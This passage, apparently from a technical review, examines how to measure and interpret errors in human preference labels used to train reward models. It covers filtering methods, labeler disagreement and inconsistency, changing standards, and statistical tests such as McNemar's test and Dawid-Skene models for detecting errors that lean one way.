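Some flagged labels are right and some unflagged ones are wrong. If a method flags a share f of the labels, the error rate is

error rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where a is the share of flagged labels that are wrong and b is the share of unflagged labels that are wrong. A study that reports only f leaves out the two numbers needed to interpret it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is unusual in providing evidence on both. The researchers sampled pairs whose labels their filter had kept or swapped, and asked people whether they agreed. They repeated this with two of the company's older reward models as the filter:

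| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Two reward models trained with human guidance | 86% | 92% |

With the older models, people rejected 40% of the swaps and 29% of the labels that the filter had left alone. If the same rates applied to a dataset with 25% of its labels flagged, the error rate would be 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.29, or about 37%. If only 40% of the flagged labels and 5% of the others were wrong, it would be about 14%. Both are compatible with the 25% that Wang and colleagues found. (The Skywork rates come from mostly synthetic data, and some of the disagreement is probably over ambiguous pairs.)

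Close pairs are one reason correct labels get flagged. Xu and colleagues explain that a margin can be low because the label conflicts with what the reward model has learned, or because the model has little basis for preferring either answer. The two questions about running could easily have had a margin of −0.003 instead of 0.003, and the label would then have been suspect. Another reason is that HH-RLHF combines two tasks. A model that has learned from the helpfulness pairs to reward detailed answers may score a refusal lower even when a crowdworker correctly preferred it.

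### How a biased dataset can look clean

These methods look for labels that don't fit a pattern, so they work badly when the pattern itself is wrong. Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Hurried labelers handle 950 of the 1,000 and always pick the longer answer, which is a mistake in 40% of them, or 380 pairs. Careful labelers handle the other 50 and are always right, so they pick the shorter answer in 20. The methods would probably flag those 20 correct labels and miss the 380 mistakes.

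A reward model trained on these labels may learn only to prefer longer answers. In that case, it gives a negative margin to only 20 labels, all from the careful labelers and all correct. The dataset appears 98% clean, although 38% of its labels are wrong. Swapping those 20 labels would increase the number of errors from 380 to 400.

Training ten models instead of one wouldn't help, because all ten learn from the same biased labels. Cross-validation has the same weakness, because the held-out data is just as biased as the rest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their filter, which may fail when errors resemble the regular patterns in correct labels.

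Datasets labelled by a single language model are especially likely to look clean. If GPT-4 consistently favoured a certain style when it scored UltraFeedback, a classifier could learn that preference and predict the labels well. It would then flag few labels, even if many were wrong.

An outside judge can catch a bias in the labels only if it doesn't share that bias. Language models often favour long answers, so Xu and colleagues told Claude to prefer concise ones. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their trained models, and their published prompt includes an instruction to ignore length. The Skywork researchers noticed that their language models' labels had strong biases, which differed between models. Combining several models may cancel out some of these biases, but not one that all the models share. In the Skywork experiments, filtering the data with language models alone improved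 a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with human labels improved the score by 2.3.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested another method for finding biased labels. The researchers took helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or tell them what they want to hear. They then estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on a separate validation set, and flagged those that seemed to reduce it. This found the changed labels better than any method they compared it with.

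But more than 90% of the labels in this test were unchanged, so the added bias was an exception in the data. The method also depends on the validation labels. If they favoured long answers too, training on the biased pairs would improve the model's validation performance, and the method would have no basis for flagging those pairs.

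## Disagreement that is not a mistake

An expert and a labeler can pick different answers without either being wrong. They may have different tastes or interpret the prompt differently, or one of them may have had no real preference before being asked to choose. The evidence on how often this happens comes mainly from pairs that several people labeled and from people who rated the same thing twice.

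### Why labelers disagree

Preference datasets usually come with one label per pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels behind MultiPref, which has four per pair, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers each, including pairs that NVIDIA had left out because labelers disagreed too much. Its labelers scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

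They called a pair "diverging" if labelers preferred different answers and at least one labeler's preference was more than slight. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of these contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then classified 50 more from each dataset and agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62). A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%:

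| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal because the model says it can't | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
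| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of the examples are mundane. One model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as a server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. People could reasonably prefer either response in each example.

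The last row counts faults in the answers that some labelers missed or took less seriously than others did. Most labels that fail the factual standard should fall in this row, though it doesn't count wrong labels. Multiplying its figures by the share of contested pairs gives 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5.8% in HelpSteer2. These estimates are rough because the researchers classified at most 150 pairs per dataset. They also leave out pairs where every labeler missed the same false claim, because nobody disagreed.

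Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than labelers' mistakes. Yeh's lab members also disagreed mainly over criteria, thresholds and subjective questions. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the labelers. One person may choose the 356-word answer because they want the detail, and another because length looks like effort. Both labels would count as a matter of style, although the second person used length as a shortcut. Distinguishing these two reasons requires a statistical test over many pairs.

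### What reward models learn from contested pairs

A majority vote records A whether all four labelers prefer A or three prefer A and one prefers B. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when some labelers significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The average difference was still 0.86 on pairs that most labelers had called ties.

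The researchers also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a sign of a contested pair. They calculated the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed one, where 50% means the gap is no help. For ordinary reward models, the result was between 40% and 49%. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident overall but no better at identifying contested pairs. Automatic relabelling methods that look for ambiguous pairs among those with gaps near zero will therefore miss many of the pairs that people disagree about.

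Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and a larger difference in either direction counts as a preference. Suppose A's mean score is one point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of labelers will prefer A and almost none will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 57% will prefer A and 31% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give the same one-point gap in both cases.

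This model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary models did. It ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed-upon one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% of the time on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the whole spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are modest improvements.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of those where labelers agreed. If labelers were evenly split on the contested pairs, this judge would disagree with a randomly chosen labeler on about 37% of them, or 14% of the dataset. An automatic audit using this judge would flag those labels as suspect even if nobody had made a mistake.

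### People who disagree with themselves

Taste can't explain why one person gives different answers to the same question. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some survey questions were only weakly related to the answers the same people had given earlier. He concluded that many had no opinion and were answering anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback on language models has this problem. They distinguish three kinds of response that don't record a settled preference:

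- **Non-attitudes**, where the person has no preference at all. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
- **Constructed preferences**, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. It could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
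- **Measurement artifacts**, where the task went wrong. One model merely repeated the user's question, and the same person rated this 47 and 1, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers in their own conversations with language models, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They looked only at inconsistent ratings and don't report how many repeated ratings were consistent, so we can't tell from the 57% what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

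### Similar prompts as a substitute for repeats

People rarely rate the same item twice in public datasets, so Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is from similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were.

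In PRISM, comparing a person's scores on similar prompts is a poor substitute for having them score the same answer twice. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person scored two different answers and may have liked one better. An appendix reports far more inconsistent PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger count probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. The claim that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs fits the larger count much better, so it may include those answers too.

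The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words:

| Request | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

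One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the 91 raters on average also rated the first prompt 15 points more harmful, which wouldn't happen if the wording only made individual ratings vary at random. They may have shared a reaction to alarming words, or they may have seen a real difference. The first prompt is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second is about how to maximize power output with the automatic shutdown suppressed. The reverse-engineering prompts are better evidence of unstable judgment, because their average ratings match even though more than a fifth of raters individually gave them very different scores.

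Showing people the same pair twice gives clearer evidence, though the studies that did so included very few people. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. A switch to "about the same" apparently counted as a change. By contrast, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again much later, in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but people do seem to be more consistent when the question is well defined.

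One possible explanation for the 68% is that participants had a settled preference on every pair but reported it correctly only about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert who had the same preferences and never slipped would then agree with 80% of their labels. Another possibility is that participants had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, in which case the same expert would agree with only 68%. Most published agreement rates between experts and labelers are in or near the range from 68% to 80%, so much of the disagreement could exist even if experts and labelers had identical preferences. The 68% comes from only ten participants, which is too few to estimate how much.

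### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out PluriHarms raters with high inconsistency changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. This analysis uses neither repeated nor similar prompts. It sorts prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance for a random set of their ratings

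A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also reflect careful reading. Suppose a theme contains two prompts about helping a friend who self-harms and three asking for self-harm methods. One rater gives all five a 90, so the variance is zero. Another gives the first two a 10 and the others a 90, which produces a variance of about 1,500 and a lower average harm rating, even though this rater has not been inconsistent. Raters like the second might explain some of the strong correlation (−0.65) between the ratio and mean harm ratings, which the researchers interpret as inconsistent raters being more permissive.

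The headline figures also need correcting. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. The paper also has no comparison with removing a random half of the raters.

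Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that raters were just inattentive by pointing out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on the content and wording of the prompt. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but rating a greeting 10 and then 100 could easily be a slip. They agree that better statistical models of noise might help, but note that a response with no preference behind it should be discarded, whereas one that depends on wording still carries some information. They also reject the objection that inconsistency averages out over many labels, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect. That is correct in principle, but their evidence that the effect is systematic is the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

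They answer the complaint about cost by calculating that, in a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice, or whether filtering inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Someone whose scores vary by 30 points may still pick the same answer every time, so none of these figures is an error rate for preference pairs.

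### Rising standards

People's standards also change over time, which matters when an expert reviews an old label. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (November 2026), examines about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs of models that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison.

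Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was 1.63 points a month after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, and 1.30 on easy English ones. New voters don't fully explain it either, because the same voter, identified by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. However, the data contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical answers. The researchers also can't tell whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting flaws.

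During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. Even in 2024, changes in opposite directions for different models could have cancelled out in the total.

Suppose an expert reviewed Arena votes from May 2023 in August 2024, and the expert's standards had risen as much as the voters' had over that time. Given Arena's four buttons, the expert would answer "both are bad" on roughly 18 more pairs in every 100 than the original voters did. An audit that counted those as disagreements would treat a change in standards as mistakes by the original voters. An old label and a new expert's choice are therefore more comparable if both had to pick A or B. The lab members who called both answers bad in a quarter of their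 HH-RLHF sample may also have been judging models from 2022 by the standards of 2024. One way to measure the shift directly is to have today's judges vote on a fixed set of old pairs that earlier judges also saw.

### Whose judgment should count

If much of the disagreement is about taste, there is a good argument against using experts as the standard at all, because an expert's "correction" on a question of taste replaces the user's preference with the expert's own. Lambert explains that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better. The experts in these studies are also a narrow group, with three members of one lab for HH-RLHF and graduate students at Berkeley for Chatbot Arena. They are unlikely to want the same things as the public, and the people they overrule usually wrote the prompts.

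The errors an audit finds would also depend on whose judgments it takes as the standard. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyses the labels of four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. This is a more objective task than choosing between answers, yet Cohen's kappa between any two of them was only 0.31 to 0.41. One of them chose "neutral" most often, while another chose "contradiction" most often.

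The argument fails where facts can be checked. The Arena voter who preferred the answer with the wrong cake pan presumably wanted a cake that would fit the pan, so an expert who points out the mistake is helping that voter. A useful test is whether the user would still choose the same answer after learning what the expert knows. Most people would change their minds after learning that a claim about pan sizes was false, but the expert has no such correction to offer on a 53-word answer about necklaces. The argument also fails for technical risks, because someone rating a prompt about reactor controls may have no idea how dangerous the information is.

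An expert can establish that an answer gets a date wrong, and a user may still prefer that answer because it is clearer. Experts have good grounds to overrule users on whether the date is wrong, but much weaker grounds on whether clarity matters more. A single verdict of "B is better" combines the judgment that there is an error with the judgment of how much it matters, so a re-annotation should record them separately.

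### Sorting a disputed pair

The following procedure uses these findings together to classify a pair as a mistake, an ambiguity or a difference of values. It requires a few experts and a few people similar to the original labelers, since the labelers themselves are rarely available.

1. **Judge the pair blind.** Everyone sees the answers in random order, without the original label. They write down what a good answer to this prompt needs, and only then choose A or B. They also mark whether the answers are about equal or both bad.
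2. **Check the facts.** If anyone's reason depends on something checkable, such as a factual claim, a stated word limit or whether code runs, a specialist checks it and tells everyone the result. If the people who chose the faulty answer now switch, the choice was a mistake.
3. **Repeat the question.** A week or two later, the same people judge the pair again with the answers in the opposite order. If most of them switch, or most call the answers equal, the pair is ambiguous.
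4. **Clarify the task.** If people stick to opposite choices, compare their reasons. They may have read the prompt differently, or one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Tell them which reading is intended and ask again. If they now agree, the prompt or the instructions were ambiguous.
5. **Record what remains.** If people understand the task in the same way, know the same facts and still make opposite choices, they differ in values or taste.

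Labelers have to give their reasons before they choose, because people are bad at remembering and explaining what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that labelers didn't notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. Marking near-ties separately also keeps small differences from looking like conflicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time.

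One contested MultiPref prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refuses and the other complies enthusiastically. There is no fact to check, and annotators would probably make the same choice a week later. But some may have preferred the refusal because they thought the rules forbade any mention of political violence. They might switch after learning that fiction is allowed, which would mean the instructions were unclear. Any who still think a model shouldn't help with such a game disagree with the others about values.

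Dataset builders should reverse a mistaken label, and they can drop an ambiguous pair or record it as a tie. When people disagree because their values differ, the dataset should keep each person's choice, so that a model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained can learn that people disagree.

Researchers wouldn't need to do this for every disputed pair. If experts disagreed with 37% of the labels in a random sample of 1,100 pairs, about 400 pairs would be disputed. Researchers could apply the procedure to a random 100 of those and estimate what share were mistakes to within about ten percentage points.

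## How to test whether errors lean one way

Sorting disputed pairs can establish that one label is a mistake, but showing whether mistakes favour longer or more confident answers requires a large set of them. A consistent lean can matter more than the amount of disagreement, as Reidsma and Carletta (2008) explain in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Machine learning can work despite low agreement between labelers as long as their disagreements look like random noise. When the disagreements have a pattern, the model learns it along with the real patterns in the data, and its test results look better than they should.

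### Three patterns with the same error rate

Suppose experts re-annotate 1,000 pairs, and assume for now that they are always right. They prefer the longer answer in 500 pairs and the shorter answer in the other 500, and 200 of the original labels are wrong. This 20% error rate can arise in at least three ways.

Every label may have the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is 20%, as it would be if labelers misclicked on one pair in five, then 1,000 labels will contain about 200 mistakes, of which about 100 will favour the longer answer and 100 the shorter.

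The chance of error may instead rise with difficulty. *GLAD*, a statistical model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, puts it this way:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the labeler's ability and β is how easy the pair is. A labeler with an ability of 1 is wrong 5% of the time when β is 2.94 and 35% of the time when it is 0.62. If half of the 1,000 pairs are easy (β = 2.94) and half are hard (β = 0.62), 25 + 175 = 200 labels are wrong. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is longer. As long as the longer answer is better in half of the hard pairs and half of the easy ones, about 100 mistakes will again favor the longer answer and about 100 the shorter one.

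Difficulty alone can produce a high error rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the share of correct labels from labelers' ability and the differences between answers. In one special case, labelers get only about 67.5% of pairs right, even though they have no bias towards either answer. HelpSteer3, a later dataset in NVIDIA's series, provides some evidence for this pattern. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from some labelers predict agreement with another labeler whose choice was held back. The results support using preference strength as information, but they can't show whether a strong preference means a large gap in quality or a prompt that people judge more consistently.

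Finally, the errors may lean toward a feature of the answers, such as length. If labelers overvalue length, they might choose the longer answer in 160 of the mistakes and the shorter one in 40. They would then be wrong in 32% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, but in only 8% of those where the longer one is better.

| Pattern | Mistakes favouring the longer answer | Mistakes favouring the shorter answer | Error rate | Longer answer chosen |
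|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Rising with difficulty | 100 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Favouring length | 160 | 40 | 20% | 62% |

The constant and difficulty patterns are random error, and only the last pattern is directional. A method can allow for a different error rate on every pair and still miss whether the errors lean one way. For example, the training method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates each label's chance of being wrong partly from how much the two answers differ in length, but ignores which one is longer.

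### Counting the two kinds of mistake

The simplest test for direction compares the two counts of mistakes. If b mistakes favour the longer answer and c favour the shorter, McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is the squared difference between the number of mistakes in each direction, divided by the total number of mistakes. If an audit of 1,000 labels finds 200 mistakes split 100–100, the statistic is 0. If they split 160–40, it is 120² / 200 = 72. When mistakes are equally likely to go either way, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time and practically never reaches 72. The 800 correct labels don't enter the calculation, so even a huge audit gives little evidence about the direction of mistakes if it finds few of them.

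The 3.84 threshold is an approximation, and researchers often replace it with an exact calculation when there are few mistakes, which can change the conclusion. If an audit finds eight mistakes and seven favour the longer answer, the approximate p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no lean) is 0.034, while the exact one is 0.070. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each direction. Here it gives 0.039. In their calculations for 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%. The ordinary exact test was so conservative that it needed considerably more pairs to detect a real difference.

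McNemar's test can also find a lean when length has no effect on the error rate. Suppose experts prefer the longer answer in 600 pairs instead of 500, and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong. There will be about 120 mistakes favouring the shorter answer and 80 favouring the longer, because there were more chances to make the first kind. The statistic is 8, well above the threshold. Labelers did choose the longer answer less often than the experts, but only because random mistakes move any uneven split towards 50–50. Comparing error rates avoids this problem, because the rate is 20% both in pairs where the longer answer was better and in pairs where the shorter one was.

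Difficulty can also skew the test result. A short correct answer may be hard to recognise as the better one if the mistake in the longer answer is in its fifth paragraph. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 400 of 500 hard pairs and 100 of 500 easy ones. If labelers get 35% of the hard pairs and 5% of the easy pairs wrong, they make 145 mistakes favouring the longer answer and 55 favouring the shorter, which gives a statistic of 40.5. Yet within each level of difficulty, they are equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is better. The labels still contain too many wins for long answers, which affects any reward model trained on them. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since telling labelers not to reward length won't help if they need more time to read.

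### Testing several features at once

Longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, and may sound more confident. To separate these features, researchers can use a regression that predicts the original label from the expert's choice and the differences between the two answers:

P(labeler picks A) = σ(w₀ × expert + w₁ × length + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × formatting + w₄ × agreement with the user)

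The expert term is 1 if the expert prefers A and −1 if the expert prefers B. Each other term is A's value minus B's. A program can count words and headings, but a person or a language model has to rate confidence and agreement with the user, preferably without seeing the label. If errors are random and the experts are always right, only the expert term should have a nonzero weight. A positive weight on length means that, for a given expert verdict, labelers pick the longer answer too often.

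In the worked example, with length coded as 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is, the 100–100 split gives the expert's choice a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of 0. The 160–40 split gives the expert's choice a weight of 1.60 and length a weight of 0.84. Labelers then agree with the expert σ(1.60 − 0.84) = 68% of the time when the expert prefers the shorter answer, and σ(1.60 + 0.84) = 92% of the time when the expert prefers the longer one. The standard error of the length weight is about 0.10, so the lean is as clear here as in McNemar's test.

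Without the expert's choice, the regression can't distinguish a bias from good judgment. Length alone would get a weight of 0.49 in the biased data, since σ(0.49) is 0.62. It would get the same weight in a dataset with no mistakes if the longer answer really were better 62% of the time.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ran regressions without expert labels on seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to find the features rather than choosing them in advance. It broke the difference between two answers into 32 features, of which about four applied to any one pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated its effect on labelers' choices while controlling for length. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The examples suggest that this was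 because the topic wasn't relevant to those prompts, not because labelers were hostile to environmental concerns. An expert would probably have rejected the same answers, so including the expert's choice in the regression might have removed much of the effect.

Movva and colleagues also let the weights differ between labelers. In the same dataset, labelers overall preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference. An average weight near zero can therefore hide strong biases that cancel out.

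Including the expert's choice also creates a problem, because experts make mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and nobody is biased towards length. Labelers make random errors 20% of the time, and experts 16% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's researchers. An expert who prefers the shorter answer is more likely to be wrong than one who prefers the longer, because shorter answers are less often better. Labelers will therefore appear to be wrong in 33% of the pairs where the expert chose the shorter answer and 27% of those where the expert chose the longer. The regression gives length a weight of about 0.16, which is just over two standard errors from zero in 1,000 pairs. A small weight is thus weak evidence of bias unless several experts judged each pair, which makes their combined verdict more reliable.

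### How many pairs and how many features

With 20 features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. Researchers can also name a few features before seeing the results, or look for features in half of the data and test them in the other half. Correlated features are a harder problem. If the length and formatting differences have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights more than double, and the regression may show that one of them matters without showing which.

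The table gives the approximate number of mistakes that McNemar's test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a lean at the 5% threshold. It assumes that the experts prefer each kind of answer equally often:

| Split of mistakes | Mistakes needed | Pairs needed at a 20% error rate | Pairs needed at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 60–40 | 194 | 970 | 1,940 |
| 55–45 | 783 | 3,900 | 7,800 |

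Detecting a 60–40 split takes about 194 mistakes when testing one feature, and about 370 when testing 20 with a Bonferroni correction. The random sample of 1,100 HH-RLHF pairs suggested earlier would contain about 143 mistakes if the error rate is 13%. That is enough to detect a split of about 62–38 if only one feature is tested, but probably not a more even one.

These numbers also assume that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when one person makes many of them or when labelers share instructions and working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work might shift many labelers' choices in the same direction. They have no data showing that it does, but they explain how to adjust for such groups:

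design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of labels in each group and ρ is the correlation between labels in the same group. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. In their illustration, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, are as informative as about 48 independent ones. If the 200 mistakes in the worked example came from 20 labelers who made ten each, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.9 and reduce the statistic from 72 to about 38, which is still conclusive. But if one labeler who always picks the longer answer made most of the mistakes, the result would be weak evidence about the others.

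### Adding more labelers

Repetition tests whether different people make mistakes on the same pairs. Researchers collect several new labels for each pair, take the majority choice, and check how quickly the error rate falls as they add labelers. If each of three labelers is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

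With five labelers, the majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. But on pairs where each labeler is wrong 60% of the time, perhaps because a false answer is more persuasive than a true one, voting increases the error rate. The same formula gives 64.8% for three labelers and 68.3% for five.

A dataset can contain both kinds of pairs. Each row in this table starts with a 20% error rate for a single labeler:

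| How often each labeler is wrong | One labeler | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every pair | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 35% on hard pairs, 5% on easy ones | 20% | 14.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 32% if the shorter answer is better, 8% if the longer one is | 20% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| 60% on a quarter of the pairs, 6.7% on the rest | 20% | 17.2% | 17.3% | 25% |

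An error rate that stops falling, as in the last row, is a sign that most labelers get the same pairs wrong, but it doesn't show what those pairs have in common. Errors can also lean one way while the rate is still falling. In the third row, a majority vote of three leaves about 130 mistakes in 1,000 pairs, and 121 of them favour the longer answer. The vote removes more than a third of the mistakes, but the longer answer still wins in 61% of pairs, down from 62%. To detect this lean, researchers have to run the asymmetry test on the majority labels too.

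Asking the same labelers again measures their consistency, but it doesn't show whether their errors lean one way. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing how well labelers agree with one another and with their own earlier labels. Labelers who are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another probably have different perspectives. When labelers are inconsistent in both ways, the items may be ambiguous or difficult. High agreement on both measures suggests straightforward items and good labels, but labelers who all consistently favor long answers would produce the same result.

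### Estimating accuracy without trusting the experts

All the tests so far use the experts' choices as the standard, so, like agreement rates, they miss mistakes that experts and labelers share. In the earlier case, the mistakes split 100–100 and McNemar's statistic was 0. If both groups also chose a worse but longer answer in another 100 pairs, 300 labels are actually wrong, and 200 of those favour the longer answer. The error rate is then 30% and the true statistic is 33.

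A different approach is to treat everyone as fallible and estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method to do this with medical records, where the patient's true answer was unknown. Their latent-class model treats the correct category of each item as unknown and estimates it. A common way to fit the model starts with the majority vote as a first guess at the correct labels and uses it to estimate how often each labeler confuses one category with another. The next step recalculates the probable correct labels, giving more weight to reliable labelers. Both steps are repeated until the estimates settle.

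The result can differ from the majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three labelers choose category 1, but the model assigns that category a probability of only 11%. The probability is low because category 1 is rare, the two labelers often choose it by mistake, and the third labeler rarely misses it.

For preference pairs, the choice of categories determines which biases the model can detect. If the categories are "answer A is better" and "answer B is better", with the answers in random order, the model can detect a habit of picking whichever answer comes first but not a preference for longer answers. To detect that preference, researchers need to recode the labels as "longer is better" and "shorter is better". They also need a model that gives each labeler a separate error rate for each category, which *Error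 Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the two-coin model. The simpler one-coin model gives each labeler a single error rate, so it assumes that errors don't lean either way.

The labelers in the worked example pick the longer answer in 92% of the pairs where it is better and 32% of those where it isn't. Suppose three of them judge a pair, and two pick the longer answer. If the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, the probability that it is better in this one is

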